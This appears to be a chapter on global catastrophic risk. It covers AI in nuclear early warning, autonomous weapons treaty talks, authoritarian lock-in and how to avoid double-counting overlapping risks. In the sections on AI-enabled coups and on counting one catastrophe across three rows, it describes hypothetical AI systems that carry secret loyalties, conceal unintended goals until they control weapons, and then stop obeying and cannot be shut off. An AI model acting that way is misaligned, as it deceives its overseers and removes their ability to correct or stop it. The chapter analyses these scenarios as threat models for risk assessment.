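In *AI in military decision-making*, a chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, Garcia (2025) calls the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk in military AI. Those systems detect attacks, inform leaders and transmit their orders. AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it only analysed warning data and could not launch missiles by itself.

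The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Petrov's scepticism makes sense statistically, because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, that the system always detects one, and that it also gives a false alarm once every ten years on average. The proportion of alarms that are real is then about

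0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%.

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the proportion would rise to about 9%. That would be a real improvement, but it could still leave everyone in more danger, because the annual chance of a mistaken launch is

(false alarms per year) × (chance that people act on a false alarm).

If officers and leaders act on 1% of the old system's false alarms, the annual chance is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If they come to trust the new system so much that they act on 20% of its false alarms, the annual chance is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Over a century, the chance rises from 9.5% to 18%, even though the new system raises only a tenth as many false alarms. Trusting a machine too readily is called *automation bias*, and Ruhl lists it among the specific dangers of military AI.

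The Global Challenges Foundation says that users often find decision support systems hard to understand and trust because the systems have limited predictability and transparency. An officer who cannot see why a system has raised an alarm can't check its reasoning as Petrov did. The Foundation also warns that competition may lead countries to deploy such systems before testing them enough. Nuclear warning is especially difficult because developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack and have to rely on simulations.

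AI could also make nuclear war less likely if it compared readings from several sensors faster than people can and gave leaders more time to think. Outsiders can explain how AI could raise or lower the danger, but they have little basis for estimating by how much, because the effect depends on how people use it and governments keep most of the relevant facts secret.

The severity is less uncertain. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could ruin enough harvests to starve more than 5 billion people. That death toll would be several times the one-tenth threshold, and such a war could plausibly cause civilisation to collapse. On this route, military AI is dangerous to the extent that it raises the chance of a war that was already possible.

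### The case for precision

Some people think autonomy could make war less deadly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine need not shoot first to protect itself and does not panic or take revenge, so it might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In 2018 the United States submitted a paper to the UN talks on how such technologies could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate.

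These benefits are possible, and it is hard to defend the claim that autonomous weapons will always kill more civilians. But the benefits apply to each attack, and cheap weapons may lead to more attacks. If autonomy halved the civilian deaths per strike but armies carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The benefits also depend on the owner wanting to obey the law, because a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians can also be used to target civilians.

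Precision does even less to reduce the danger to civilisation, because an accurate weapon can start an unintended war as easily as an inaccurate one. If accurate weapons could find and destroy a country's nuclear missiles, that country might keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice, giving it less time to recognise a false alarm.

### Treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In August 2026, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to adopt new rules (ICRC, 2026).

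The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supportive countries in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST says some of them were only open to the idea. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

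*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan but detailed. The proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still said that states would "negotiate" the instrument and that it would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

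Under the final agreement, a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

A binding treaty would probably do most to limit mass production, which matters most to Russell's argument. If few states built large stockpiles of autonomous weapons, small groups would have few places to get them. The treaty would do less to restrict software in nuclear warning systems, since that software analyses data and does not select and attack targets.

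### American and Chinese statements on human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same week. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then announced that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first applying this to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

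Under the narrower wording, "major" rather than "any", a person would have to approve the start of a war, but an automated ship could still fire the first shot of an unplanned one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, since people were involved when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado.

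An earlier agreement between the countries was narrower and more explicit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the warning data on which a leader would base that decision.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel would address unintended escalation more directly than a general promise about human control, because each side could ask whether an attack was deliberate. It would help only if officials had time to use it before their own systems responded.

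## Authoritarian politics: when a bad regime cannot be undone

A ruler with enough autonomous weapons might no longer need soldiers' consent. That would make power easier to seize and could have an even greater effect on how long the ruler kept it.

### Four dangers that lists run together

WIRED's "tyrannical leader" could refer to any of four dangers, which differ in scale and in how easily people can undo them.

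A reckless leader might start a war or mishandle a crisis. The leader need not be a tyrant, since a freely elected one can also make a terrible decision about nuclear weapons. This danger comes from one person's judgement and mostly ends when that person leaves office.

Democratic decline is the weakening of courts, legislatures, elections and the press until they can no longer restrain the government. It is usually gradual and often reversible. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) judge in *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2025, mainly because power shifted from other institutions to the president. They also find that its elections remained largely unaffected, so on their account voters can still replace the government.

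A totalitarian state tries to control private life as well as politics. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years. But they ruled only one small country, and Vietnam's army drove them from power in January 1979.

Of the four threats, only a world regime that nobody can remove would be an existential catastrophe in itself. The others could lead to one by causing some other disaster or by growing into such a regime. We may learn little about one danger from evidence about another. For example, the millions of deaths under Stalin prove that totalitarian rule is terrible, but not that it can last.

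### What the democracy figures measure

Nord and colleagues use data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries' institutions. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, or 74% of humanity, live in the autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Thirty-five of the autocracies are "closed", meaning they lack even formally competitive national elections. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and advancing in 18.

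The true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, because 21 countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Democracy has fallen to about its 1995 level when averaged across countries, but to its 1978 level when averaged across people. India accounts for much of this gap, since it has more than a sixth of the world's people and V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy.

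The American organisation Freedom House also finds a decline in its own, separate ratings. Richter (2026), in *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, reports that Freedom House's scores worsened in 54 countries and improved in 35 in 2025, which was the twentieth consecutive year of decline. Yet the share of countries rated "Free" has stayed at around 45% since 2005.

None of these figures measures the chance of a permanent world regime. V-Dem's main index rates current conditions, such as the fairness of elections, freedom of speech and limits on executive power, not how hard it would be for people to regain freedoms they have lost. If a closed autocracy found a way to make itself permanent, its score might not change. The 92 autocracies are also separate governments, and many of them are rivals.

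According to V-Dem, 70% of autocracies that start to become more democratic succeed. But this figure leaves out autocracies that never start, which are the most relevant to lock-in.

The data still have some indirect bearing on the danger of a world regime, because any powerful autocracy might try to dominate other countries, and rich democracies are among those best able to resist. When V-Dem weights countries by the size of their economies, democracy is at its lowest level in more than 50 years. This weighted average is probably a better guide to the danger than the number of autocracies.

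### Caplan's account of how totalitarian regimes end

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident. If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if it was an accident, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

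Caplan, an economist, thinks the fall of Nazi Germany was largely an accident. The regime fell because it lost a war, not because Germans rose against it. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan argues that with such a policy, Hitler would probably have ruled until he died.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were secure even while their policies starved millions of people. Caplan therefore argues that communist rule softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because it had become unworkable. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping allowed farming to become largely private, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have prevented Gorbachev's reforms by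 considering only hardliners for the top job.

The new leaders were less committed partly because they could compare their countries with freer and richer ones. Senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian state with free rivals can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with foreigners, as Albania and North Korea did. But it then stops learning from other countries, falls behind them in wealth and weapons, and may become weak enough for them to overthrow.

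A world government would not face this choice, because it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Its officials would also have no existing example of a better society. The three totalitarian states that divide the world in George Orwell's *1984* would be nearly as stable, because each would have to keep up only with two other stagnant states. The main danger to such a system would be a breakaway country that became free and made the rest look bad.

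Many historians give more weight than Caplan does to the Soviet economy's stagnation in the 1980s. The two explanations are compatible if stagnation troubled Soviet leaders because it left them behind the West. But there are too few cases to separate the causes with much confidence, and Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically a single observation.

Caplan expects better surveillance to help rulers find dissidents but not to make their regimes last much longer, because fear already kept most people quiet. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to do this in the Soviet Union. He thinks a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party is a bigger danger to a regime. He therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose such people, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive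 indefinitely.

### From a thousand years to a century

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. If the chance p is the same in each of the ten centuries, then

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.95
p ≈ 0.5% per century.

That is about 1 in 200, or 5,000 times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from asteroids and comets this century. The comparison is rough, because a regime that lasts a thousand years and then falls may not be an existential catastrophe.

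The assumption of constant risk doesn't fit Caplan's own argument. He considers world government unrealistic today but thinks that over a few centuries it "seems likely to gradually emerge". On that view, the risk is below 0.5% this century and higher in later ones. Someone who expects advanced AI to make lasting control possible within decades would put this century's risk above 0.5%. If half of the 5% fell in this century, its risk would be 2.5%.

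Caplan lowers his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. These figures are hard to reconcile with his claim that world government is likely. For the overall chance to be only 5%, the chance that all countries merge into one can be at most about 20%, since 20% of 25% is 5%. If the chance of a merger were even 50%, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. He may mean a looser kind of union, but he doesn't say so.

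The two conditional figures, which differ by a factor of 250, are more informative than the 5% because they show what Caplan thinks the risk depends on. His figures for cheap and accurate genetic screening differ much less, at 3% if parents control its use and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks the danger into three steps: a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates much or all of the world, and then entrenches itself. Clare puts the chance of all three happening over roughly the next century at below 1%. If entrenchment is possible, Clare gives an attempt at it a 5% chance of success, so the earlier steps must have a combined chance below 20%.

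"Below 1%" covers a wide range. *David Althaus's Shortform* cites Clare's estimate of about a 1 in 30,000 chance of indefinite world control, which is some 300 times smaller than 1%. Althaus thinks the chance that a totalitarian regime will control a non-trivial part of humanity's future is considerably higher than that.

The disagreement is partly about which outcome is being estimated. An earlier 80,000 Hours profile calls Caplan's 5% much too high because most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual, but Caplan's estimate only requires a regime to last a thousand years. Ord gives no separate figure for tyranny. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that his 1-in-50 estimate for "other anthropogenic risks" combines dystopias with nanotechnology, aliens and other dangers.

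### Replacing the people whom rulers need

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces waiting for them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

A ruler can survive some refusals to obey orders, but not if nearly everyone refuses. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government removed him and other units carried out the killing.

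Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a very small group could seize power without persuading many people to help, even in an established democracy. The argument concerns AI that is more broadly capable than people and covers three situations.

- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
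- People who build AI give it a secret loyalty, which it keeps after a government or army starts using it.
- A few people have sole access to far better AI than anyone else, and use its help with planning, persuasion, weapons and hacking to gain power.

The first situation requires AI to do a state's physical work as well as its office work. A government with AI officials and human soldiers still needs the soldiers, so autonomous weapons matter more here than their ability to kill would suggest. Ten thousand armed machines would be a small force against a foreign army, but they might be enough to protect a palace whose human guards had walked away.

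Rose Hadshar, who also wrote the 2025 analysis, thinks that power could become concentrated without a coup. In an interview, she says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may fail against a group with a huge, fast AI workforce. Elections might continue but no longer decide much.

The 2025 analysis proposes a safeguard for each situation. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Auditors can examine systems for secret loyalties before governments rely on them. Developers can also share their best systems with several institutions, so no single office has a monopoly, and governments can buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

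These safeguards carry their own risks. Wider access makes a monopoly less likely but gives more people a chance to misuse the systems. Training AI to disobey some orders may also conflict with keeping it correctable. A military system should refuse an order to arrest the legislature but still let its operators switch it off. If developers fail to train it to distinguish these cases, a safeguard against coups could make rogue AI more likely.

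80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might also remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Rules that one office can change alone therefore offer little protection against the person who runs that office. A rule would be harder to remove if courts, legislators and outside auditors all had to agree to the change, though this would help only if the AI systems' operators could not ignore the rule.

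Someone who uses AI to seize power might not stay in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant points out that such a person has to trust the AI, because few people are left to supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would make it much easier for the AI to take over, so an attempt to create a permanent human dictatorship could end in permanent rule by AI.

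Caplan doubted in 2008 that a country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest, as Bostrom had suggested it might. He argued in a footnote that modern communications would prevent the country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. This objection is reasonable if several developers stay close in capability, but weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead before others caught up.

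To achieve lock-in, a regime that took power in one country through a coup would still have to dominate its rivals or persuade them to submit. Clare's low estimate depends partly on other countries resisting, since a totalitarian superpower would be bad for nearly all of them. Althaus singles out this expectation as a possible point of disagreement. Even countries with a motive to resist may not do so, because each may prefer to let the others take the risk.

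### How close a regime could come to permanence

Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, longer than most totalitarian regimes. If such a regime has a 1-in-70 chance of ending in any year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is (1 − 1/70)¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07%, roughly a twentieth as high. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk a thousand times lower still. New technology might plausibly achieve the twentyfold reduction, but the further thousandfold reduction would require a regime unlike any in history.

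The table considers which ways out might remain in three cases.

| Way out | Historical regimes | Surveillance state with free rivals | Surveillance state without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Ended Nazi and Khmer Rouge rule | Open, unless nuclear weapons deter attack | Closed |
| Popular revolt | Worked when forces refused to shoot | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Reform by a successor | Softened Soviet and Chinese rule | Open | Open, unless AI or a long-lived ruler removes succession |
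| Loss of belief among elites | Helped to end Soviet rule | Open | Weaker, with no better society to see |
| Break-up into rival states | Followed the Soviet collapse | Possible | Possible, and would restore competition |

North Korea is the most difficult historical case for Caplan's argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, the second time three years after his chapter appeared. Kim Jong Un is widely believed to have attended school in Switzerland, but exposure to a rich democracy did not make him a reformer. Chinese support and, since 2006, nuclear weapons have helped the regime survive even though the country has fallen far behind South Korea. A weak regime that can destroy a neighbour's cities may be safe from invasion for a very long time, so foreign defeat is probably less likely to end such regimes than Caplan thought.

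Surveillance has a weaker record of keeping regimes in power. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and at least 170,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. The Stasi knew a great deal about public discontent, but this did not save the regime once the Soviet Union would not send troops and East German leaders lost their nerve. This fits Caplan's view that watching ordinary people does little to make a regime last.

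AI could change this because it would not need a quarter of a million people to do the watching. It could also search decades of officials' messages for signs of doubt, to find the secret sceptics who Caplan thought would escape ordinary surveillance. Other specialists seem more worried than he was. A horizon scan of global catastrophic risks ranked "supercharged surveillance states" seventh among 15 emerging or neglected issues, according to Cremades (2026), who co-wrote it.

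Even with such tools, a surveillance state with free rivals would probably not be an existential catastrophe. If it permanently controlled a fifth of humanity's future and made that part worthless, the loss would be enormous but well below the 50% cut-off that Greaves considers reasonable, let alone 90%. Such a state could still do more harm over the centuries than any regime in history.

A regime without rivals can be undone only through its own members, who might lose interest, quarrel, or choose a successor who wants reform. Clare describes how AI could remove even these possibilities. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army, police and computer networks and instruct it to preserve the regime after the dictator's death. The system would not age, and its keepers could check its goals against stored copies, much as computers detect and correct errors in data.

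Of the three cases, only this one comes close to permanence, and it requires the dictator to give an AI system the goals he intends, which AI developers cannot yet do reliably. If he made a small mistake, the system might preserve something other than what he intended, and exact copying would then preserve the mistake.

### Objections to the argument

Institutions change even when their members try hard to preserve them. Later generations reinterpret the founders' words, and officials come to care more about their own comfort than about the mission. Caplan notes that totalitarian leaders shifted from trying to remake human nature to trying to keep control. This is a good reason to doubt that any human regime could stay the same for a million years.

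A regime can change without anyone becoming free. Ancient Egypt went through about thirty dynasties over nearly three thousand years, and one monarchy usually replaced another. A world tyranny could likewise drift from one cruel ideology to the next. This drift would give people repeated chances to escape, but they may never take one, and AI with fixed goals might leave them fewer chances.

Rulers may also turn on each other, as Stalin's lieutenants did when they had the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, arrested and shot within a year of Stalin's death. A small group that controlled the world through AI would have plenty to fight over, and a split could create the rival states that Caplan thinks would eventually undermine the system. One counterargument is that most power struggles change who rules rather than how. Stalin's successors did soften the regime, but they could see a freer world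 outside it, and the rulers of a global regime could not. A single person with complete control of the AI systems would have no rival powerful enough to quarrel with, but would first have to get rid of every partner.

Caplan admits that his probability involves guesswork, and his conditional figures fit poorly with his forecast of world government. He argues that people should not take a social disaster less seriously than an asteroid merely because it is harder to measure, and that explicit numbers make disagreements clearer. Both are fair reasons to give an estimate, but they don't make it reliable. The figure of 0.5% per century is best read as one informed person's view that the risk is neither negligible nor very large. A difference of a factor of two or three between estimates is too small to justify ranking tyranny above or below another threat.

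The last objection is that if tyranny is an existential risk, people can call a political opponent an existential threat and claim that almost anything is justified to keep that opponent out of power. Caplan's account of history makes this worrying, because he thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world. A government that cancelled an election to stop a would-be dictator would itself have removed a way to undo a bad regime.

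The best protection against this misuse is to ask the same questions about every government, including one we support. Can voters still replace it? Will officials obey a court that rules against it? Could soldiers and police still refuse an illegal order, or have machines taken over their jobs? The answers do not follow from how cruel, competent, popular or well-meaning the leader is.

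## Threats that raise other threats, and the problem of counting them twice

Autonomous weapons could help a ruler seize power, and an AI system running those weapons could then take power from the ruler. Specialists who estimate each threat separately might together count such a disaster three times, or all leave it out because each thinks it belongs to someone else's subject.

### Risk factors

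Some conditions make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. Ord calls these *risk factors*. His examples, collected in the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, include economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term to AI systems far weaker than any that could take control. Conditions that lower the risk, such as peace between great powers, are *security factors*.

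Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were at its minimum. In his notation, the factor's contribution is

Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min).

Here X is an existential catastrophe, f is the level of the factor, f_sq is its present (status quo) level and f_min is its lowest achievable level. The vertical bar means "given that". The result is in percentage points of total risk, so an analyst can compare a risk factor directly with a threat such as asteroids.

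Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war contributes 1/10 × 1/6, or about 1.7%. By this measure, it matters more than most of the individual threats he examines.

Other estimates cover less. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that war *directly* causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, by the forum writer poppinfresh (2022), estimates 1% to 2% before 2100. That figure includes cases in which civilisation survives a war but is too weak to survive the next disaster. It leaves out the effects of tension without war, because poppinfresh is unsure whether they do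 more harm than good. Tension makes cooperation harder and speeds up work on dangerous weapons, but it may also speed up work on defences and make it less likely that every country adopts the same mistaken policy. All three estimates are compatible with a figure between 1% and 2%, but this is weak evidence of agreement because they measure different things.

One difficulty with Ord's measure is that a factor can reach its minimum in several ways. The great powers might stop fighting because they trust one another, or because one of them has conquered the rest. The risk of great-power war would be close to zero in both cases, but conquest could greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. An estimate of what peace is worth therefore has to specify how it comes about.

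### Hazards, vulnerabilities and systems

Disaster researchers divide a single risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express existential risk as the product of the three.

They also classify vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a steady food supply. Others come from inaction, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from carelessness, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops. Governments keep some on purpose. For example, a nuclear force that is ready to launch on a warning deters enemies partly because it might be used, but the warning might be false. The classification helps to show where policy could make a difference, since laws can do little about the need for food but a good deal about launch procedures.

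In a 2022 paper on extreme climate change, Luke Kemp and colleagues add a fourth component, *response*, because people's reactions to a disaster can make it worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of governments restricting exports to protect their own people when food prices jump, which usually pushes prices up further.

Because the formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, removing any one of them would eliminate all of the risk. A specialist in any of the three could therefore take credit for the entire amount. There is also no agreed scale for vulnerability or exposure, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

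Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest the term global catastrophic *risk* rather than *risks*, because a list of risks tends to treat each hazard as if its danger were the same wherever it struck. Besides hazards and vulnerabilities, they consider *latent risk*, which stays dormant until circumstances change, and *amplification*, in which damage spreads far beyond a hazard's direct effects. For example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost the world billions of dollars in trade.

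*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the field for training people to think about threats separately. A summer fellowship in Cambridge, for example, sorted its fellows into groups for AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and miscellaneous topics. A fellow who wanted to study how AI might turn a coup into something worse would have had to choose one group.

The systemic approach also has drawbacks. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that talk of a "global system" can obscure the people and companies who create a danger. Their framework also doesn't give probabilities, so a government could accept all of it and still not know whether to spend additional money on courts or telescopes.

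### One catastrophe in three rows

Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in power. The army refuses to help, so the president turns to a large force of autonomous weapons run by a single AI system. The system has learned goals that its makers did not intend, but it has no reason to reveal them before the weapons are in place. The coup succeeds, and over the following years the regime comes to dominate every other country. The president then discovers that the system no longer obeys. Nobody can switch it off, because machines under its control have replaced the people who could have done so.

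*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three aspects of such an outcome: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. In this case people survive, and farms and power stations may run well, but people no longer decide anything important. We assume here that this loss of agency is permanent.

A specialist in authoritarian politics could list this catastrophe as a tyranny, because it began with a coup. A weapons specialist could reply that the coup would have failed without the machines, and an AI specialist could say that the AI caused the permanent loss. All three are right, since the catastrophe required the ruler, the weapons and the AI. But if each specialist enters its full probability in a separate row of a table, anyone who adds up the rows will count it three times.

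The probabilities below are invented. Each row is a separate route to an existential catastrophe, and at most one of them can happen.

| Route | Chance per century | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler sets up a permanent world dictatorship with human forces | 1% | Ruler |
| A ruler does so with autonomous weapons that stay obedient | 2% | Ruler, weapons |
| An AI system takes control without a coup or autonomous weapons | 2% | AI |
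| The president's coup, which ends in AI control | 3% | Ruler, weapons, AI |
| Total | 8% | |

Routes involving ambitious rulers total 6%, those involving autonomous weapons total 5%, and those involving AI with unintended goals total 5%. A table with one row for each threat could accurately show all three figures, but they add up to 16%, twice the real total.

### Four ways to assign it

| Method | Ruler | Weapons | AI | Sum |
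|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 6% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Last cause | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Fall in total risk if removed | 6% | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| Averaged share | 3% | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Sorting by first cause assigns each route to whatever set it off. The figures add up correctly, but the weapons are assigned no risk, although more than half of the total depends on them. People can also disagree about where a chain of causes starts. The president's coup might have begun with the lost election, or years earlier when a company trained the AI system badly.

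An analyst could instead assign each route to its last cause, the one that made the loss permanent. The ruler then drops from first place to last, and AI moves to the top. Two analysts could therefore agree on every probability in the table of routes and still publish opposite rankings.

The third method is Ord's measure, with zero as the minimum for each factor. It is the best guide for someone deciding what to work on, because it gives the benefit of removing each factor while the others stay as they are. But these benefits cannot be added together. Removing both the weapons and the AI would cut the risk by 7 points, rather than the 10 points their separate benefits sum to, because removing either one would prevent the president's coup. An analyst has to calculate the effect of each package of measures separately.

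This method also assumes that nothing replaces a threat that people remove. A president without autonomous weapons might bribe the army instead. If bribery restored 1 of the 5 points that the weapons had contributed, banning the weapons would cut the risk by only 4 points.

To find an averaged share, an analyst imagines removing the three factors one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averages the falls in risk that each factor produces. Removing the ruler cuts the risk by 6 points if it comes first and by 1 point if it comes last. If it comes second, it cuts the risk by 3 points when the AI is already gone, and by 1 point when the weapons are. Across the six orders, the average is

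(6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 3.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. In this example, the average gives the same result as splitting each route equally among the factors it requires, so the president's coup adds 1 point to each row.

Averaged shares always add up to the total, but they depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. If the analyst listed the weapons' hardware and software separately, the ruler's share of the president's coup would fall from a third to a quarter, even though rulers would be no less dangerous. An averaged share also understates what a ban could achieve. The share for weapons is 2%, but removing them would cut the total by 5 points.

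The simplest solution is to publish the routes themselves and let readers group them as they like. This works for four invented routes, but nobody has a complete list of the routes for real threats, and estimators often publish figures without explaining how they dealt with overlaps.

### When separate probabilities can be combined

If the rows do not overlap, and each threat could cause the catastrophe by itself, an analyst can combine them like the years in the 100-year flood example, by multiplying the chances of escaping each one and subtracting the result from 1:

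total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If two independent threats have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the probability that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two probabilities gives 30%, which is too high because it double-counts the 2% of cases in which both strike.

The formula is correct only if the probabilities refer to the same period and outcome, and if the threats are independent, meaning that learning whether one will strike does not change the chance that another will. Each probability must also be the chance that the threat would cause the catastrophe if nothing else had done so first, since humanity can die out only once. The formula does not correct double counting either. It gives 15.2% for the overlapping rows of 6%, 5% and 5%, which is still nearly twice the true 8%.

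Independence is often a poor assumption, since weak international cooperation or a reckless government could worsen several threats at once. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be somewhat positively correlated. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he recommends first assuming independence, then checking how much the result changes if the risks are fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. For the threats of 10% and 20%, the total risk is 20% if the smaller one strikes only when the larger one does, and 30% if the two never coincide.

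Correlation also affects how much removing a threat lowers the total risk. If threats of 20% and 10% are independent, removing the smaller one lowers the total from 28% to 20%. If the smaller one strikes only when the larger one does, the total is already 20%, and removing the smaller one doesn't change it. Correlation still matters when the probabilities are small. With threats of 1% and 2%, adding them gives almost the same total as the formula for independent threats (3% against 2.98%), but if they overlapped completely, the total would be 2% and work on the smaller threat would not reduce it.

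Correlation has lowered the total risk in the cases so far, but it raises the risk when civilisation could survive either of two disasters alone but not both together. Suppose a failure of the world's harvests and a collapse of world trade each have a 10% chance of happening in a century. If they are independent, the chance of both happening in the same century is 1%. If they always happen together, it is 10%, so the risk to civilisation is ten times as high.

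Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade has a similar effect on food supplies. Imports can make up for one country's bad harvest, but the loss of a major exporter is felt everywhere. An analyst who treats every threat as fatal by itself will see correlation as a reason to lower the total risk estimate, and may miss disasters that are dangerous only in combination.

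### Remedies that trade one threat for another

Trying to remove one threat can link it to another. *Democratising Risk* calls the danger of harmful remedies "response risk" and considers it high in research on existential risk. A standard example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Arnscheidt and colleagues classify its main danger as latent, because the planet would warm very quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. A war that interrupted the spraying would therefore cause a climate disaster as well.

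The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a similar objection to asteroid defence in 1994. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can in principle push a harmless one onto one, and far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. They warned that building a deflection system too early could create a danger much greater than the natural one.

Ord puts the chance of a natural impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide this century at 1 in 120,000. If the chance of someone using a deflection system to cause such an impact were higher than that, even a perfect system would cause more impacts than it prevented, on average. The threshold for misuse was about 1 in 6,000 before the asteroid search, so the search has strengthened the objection by making the threshold about twenty times lower.

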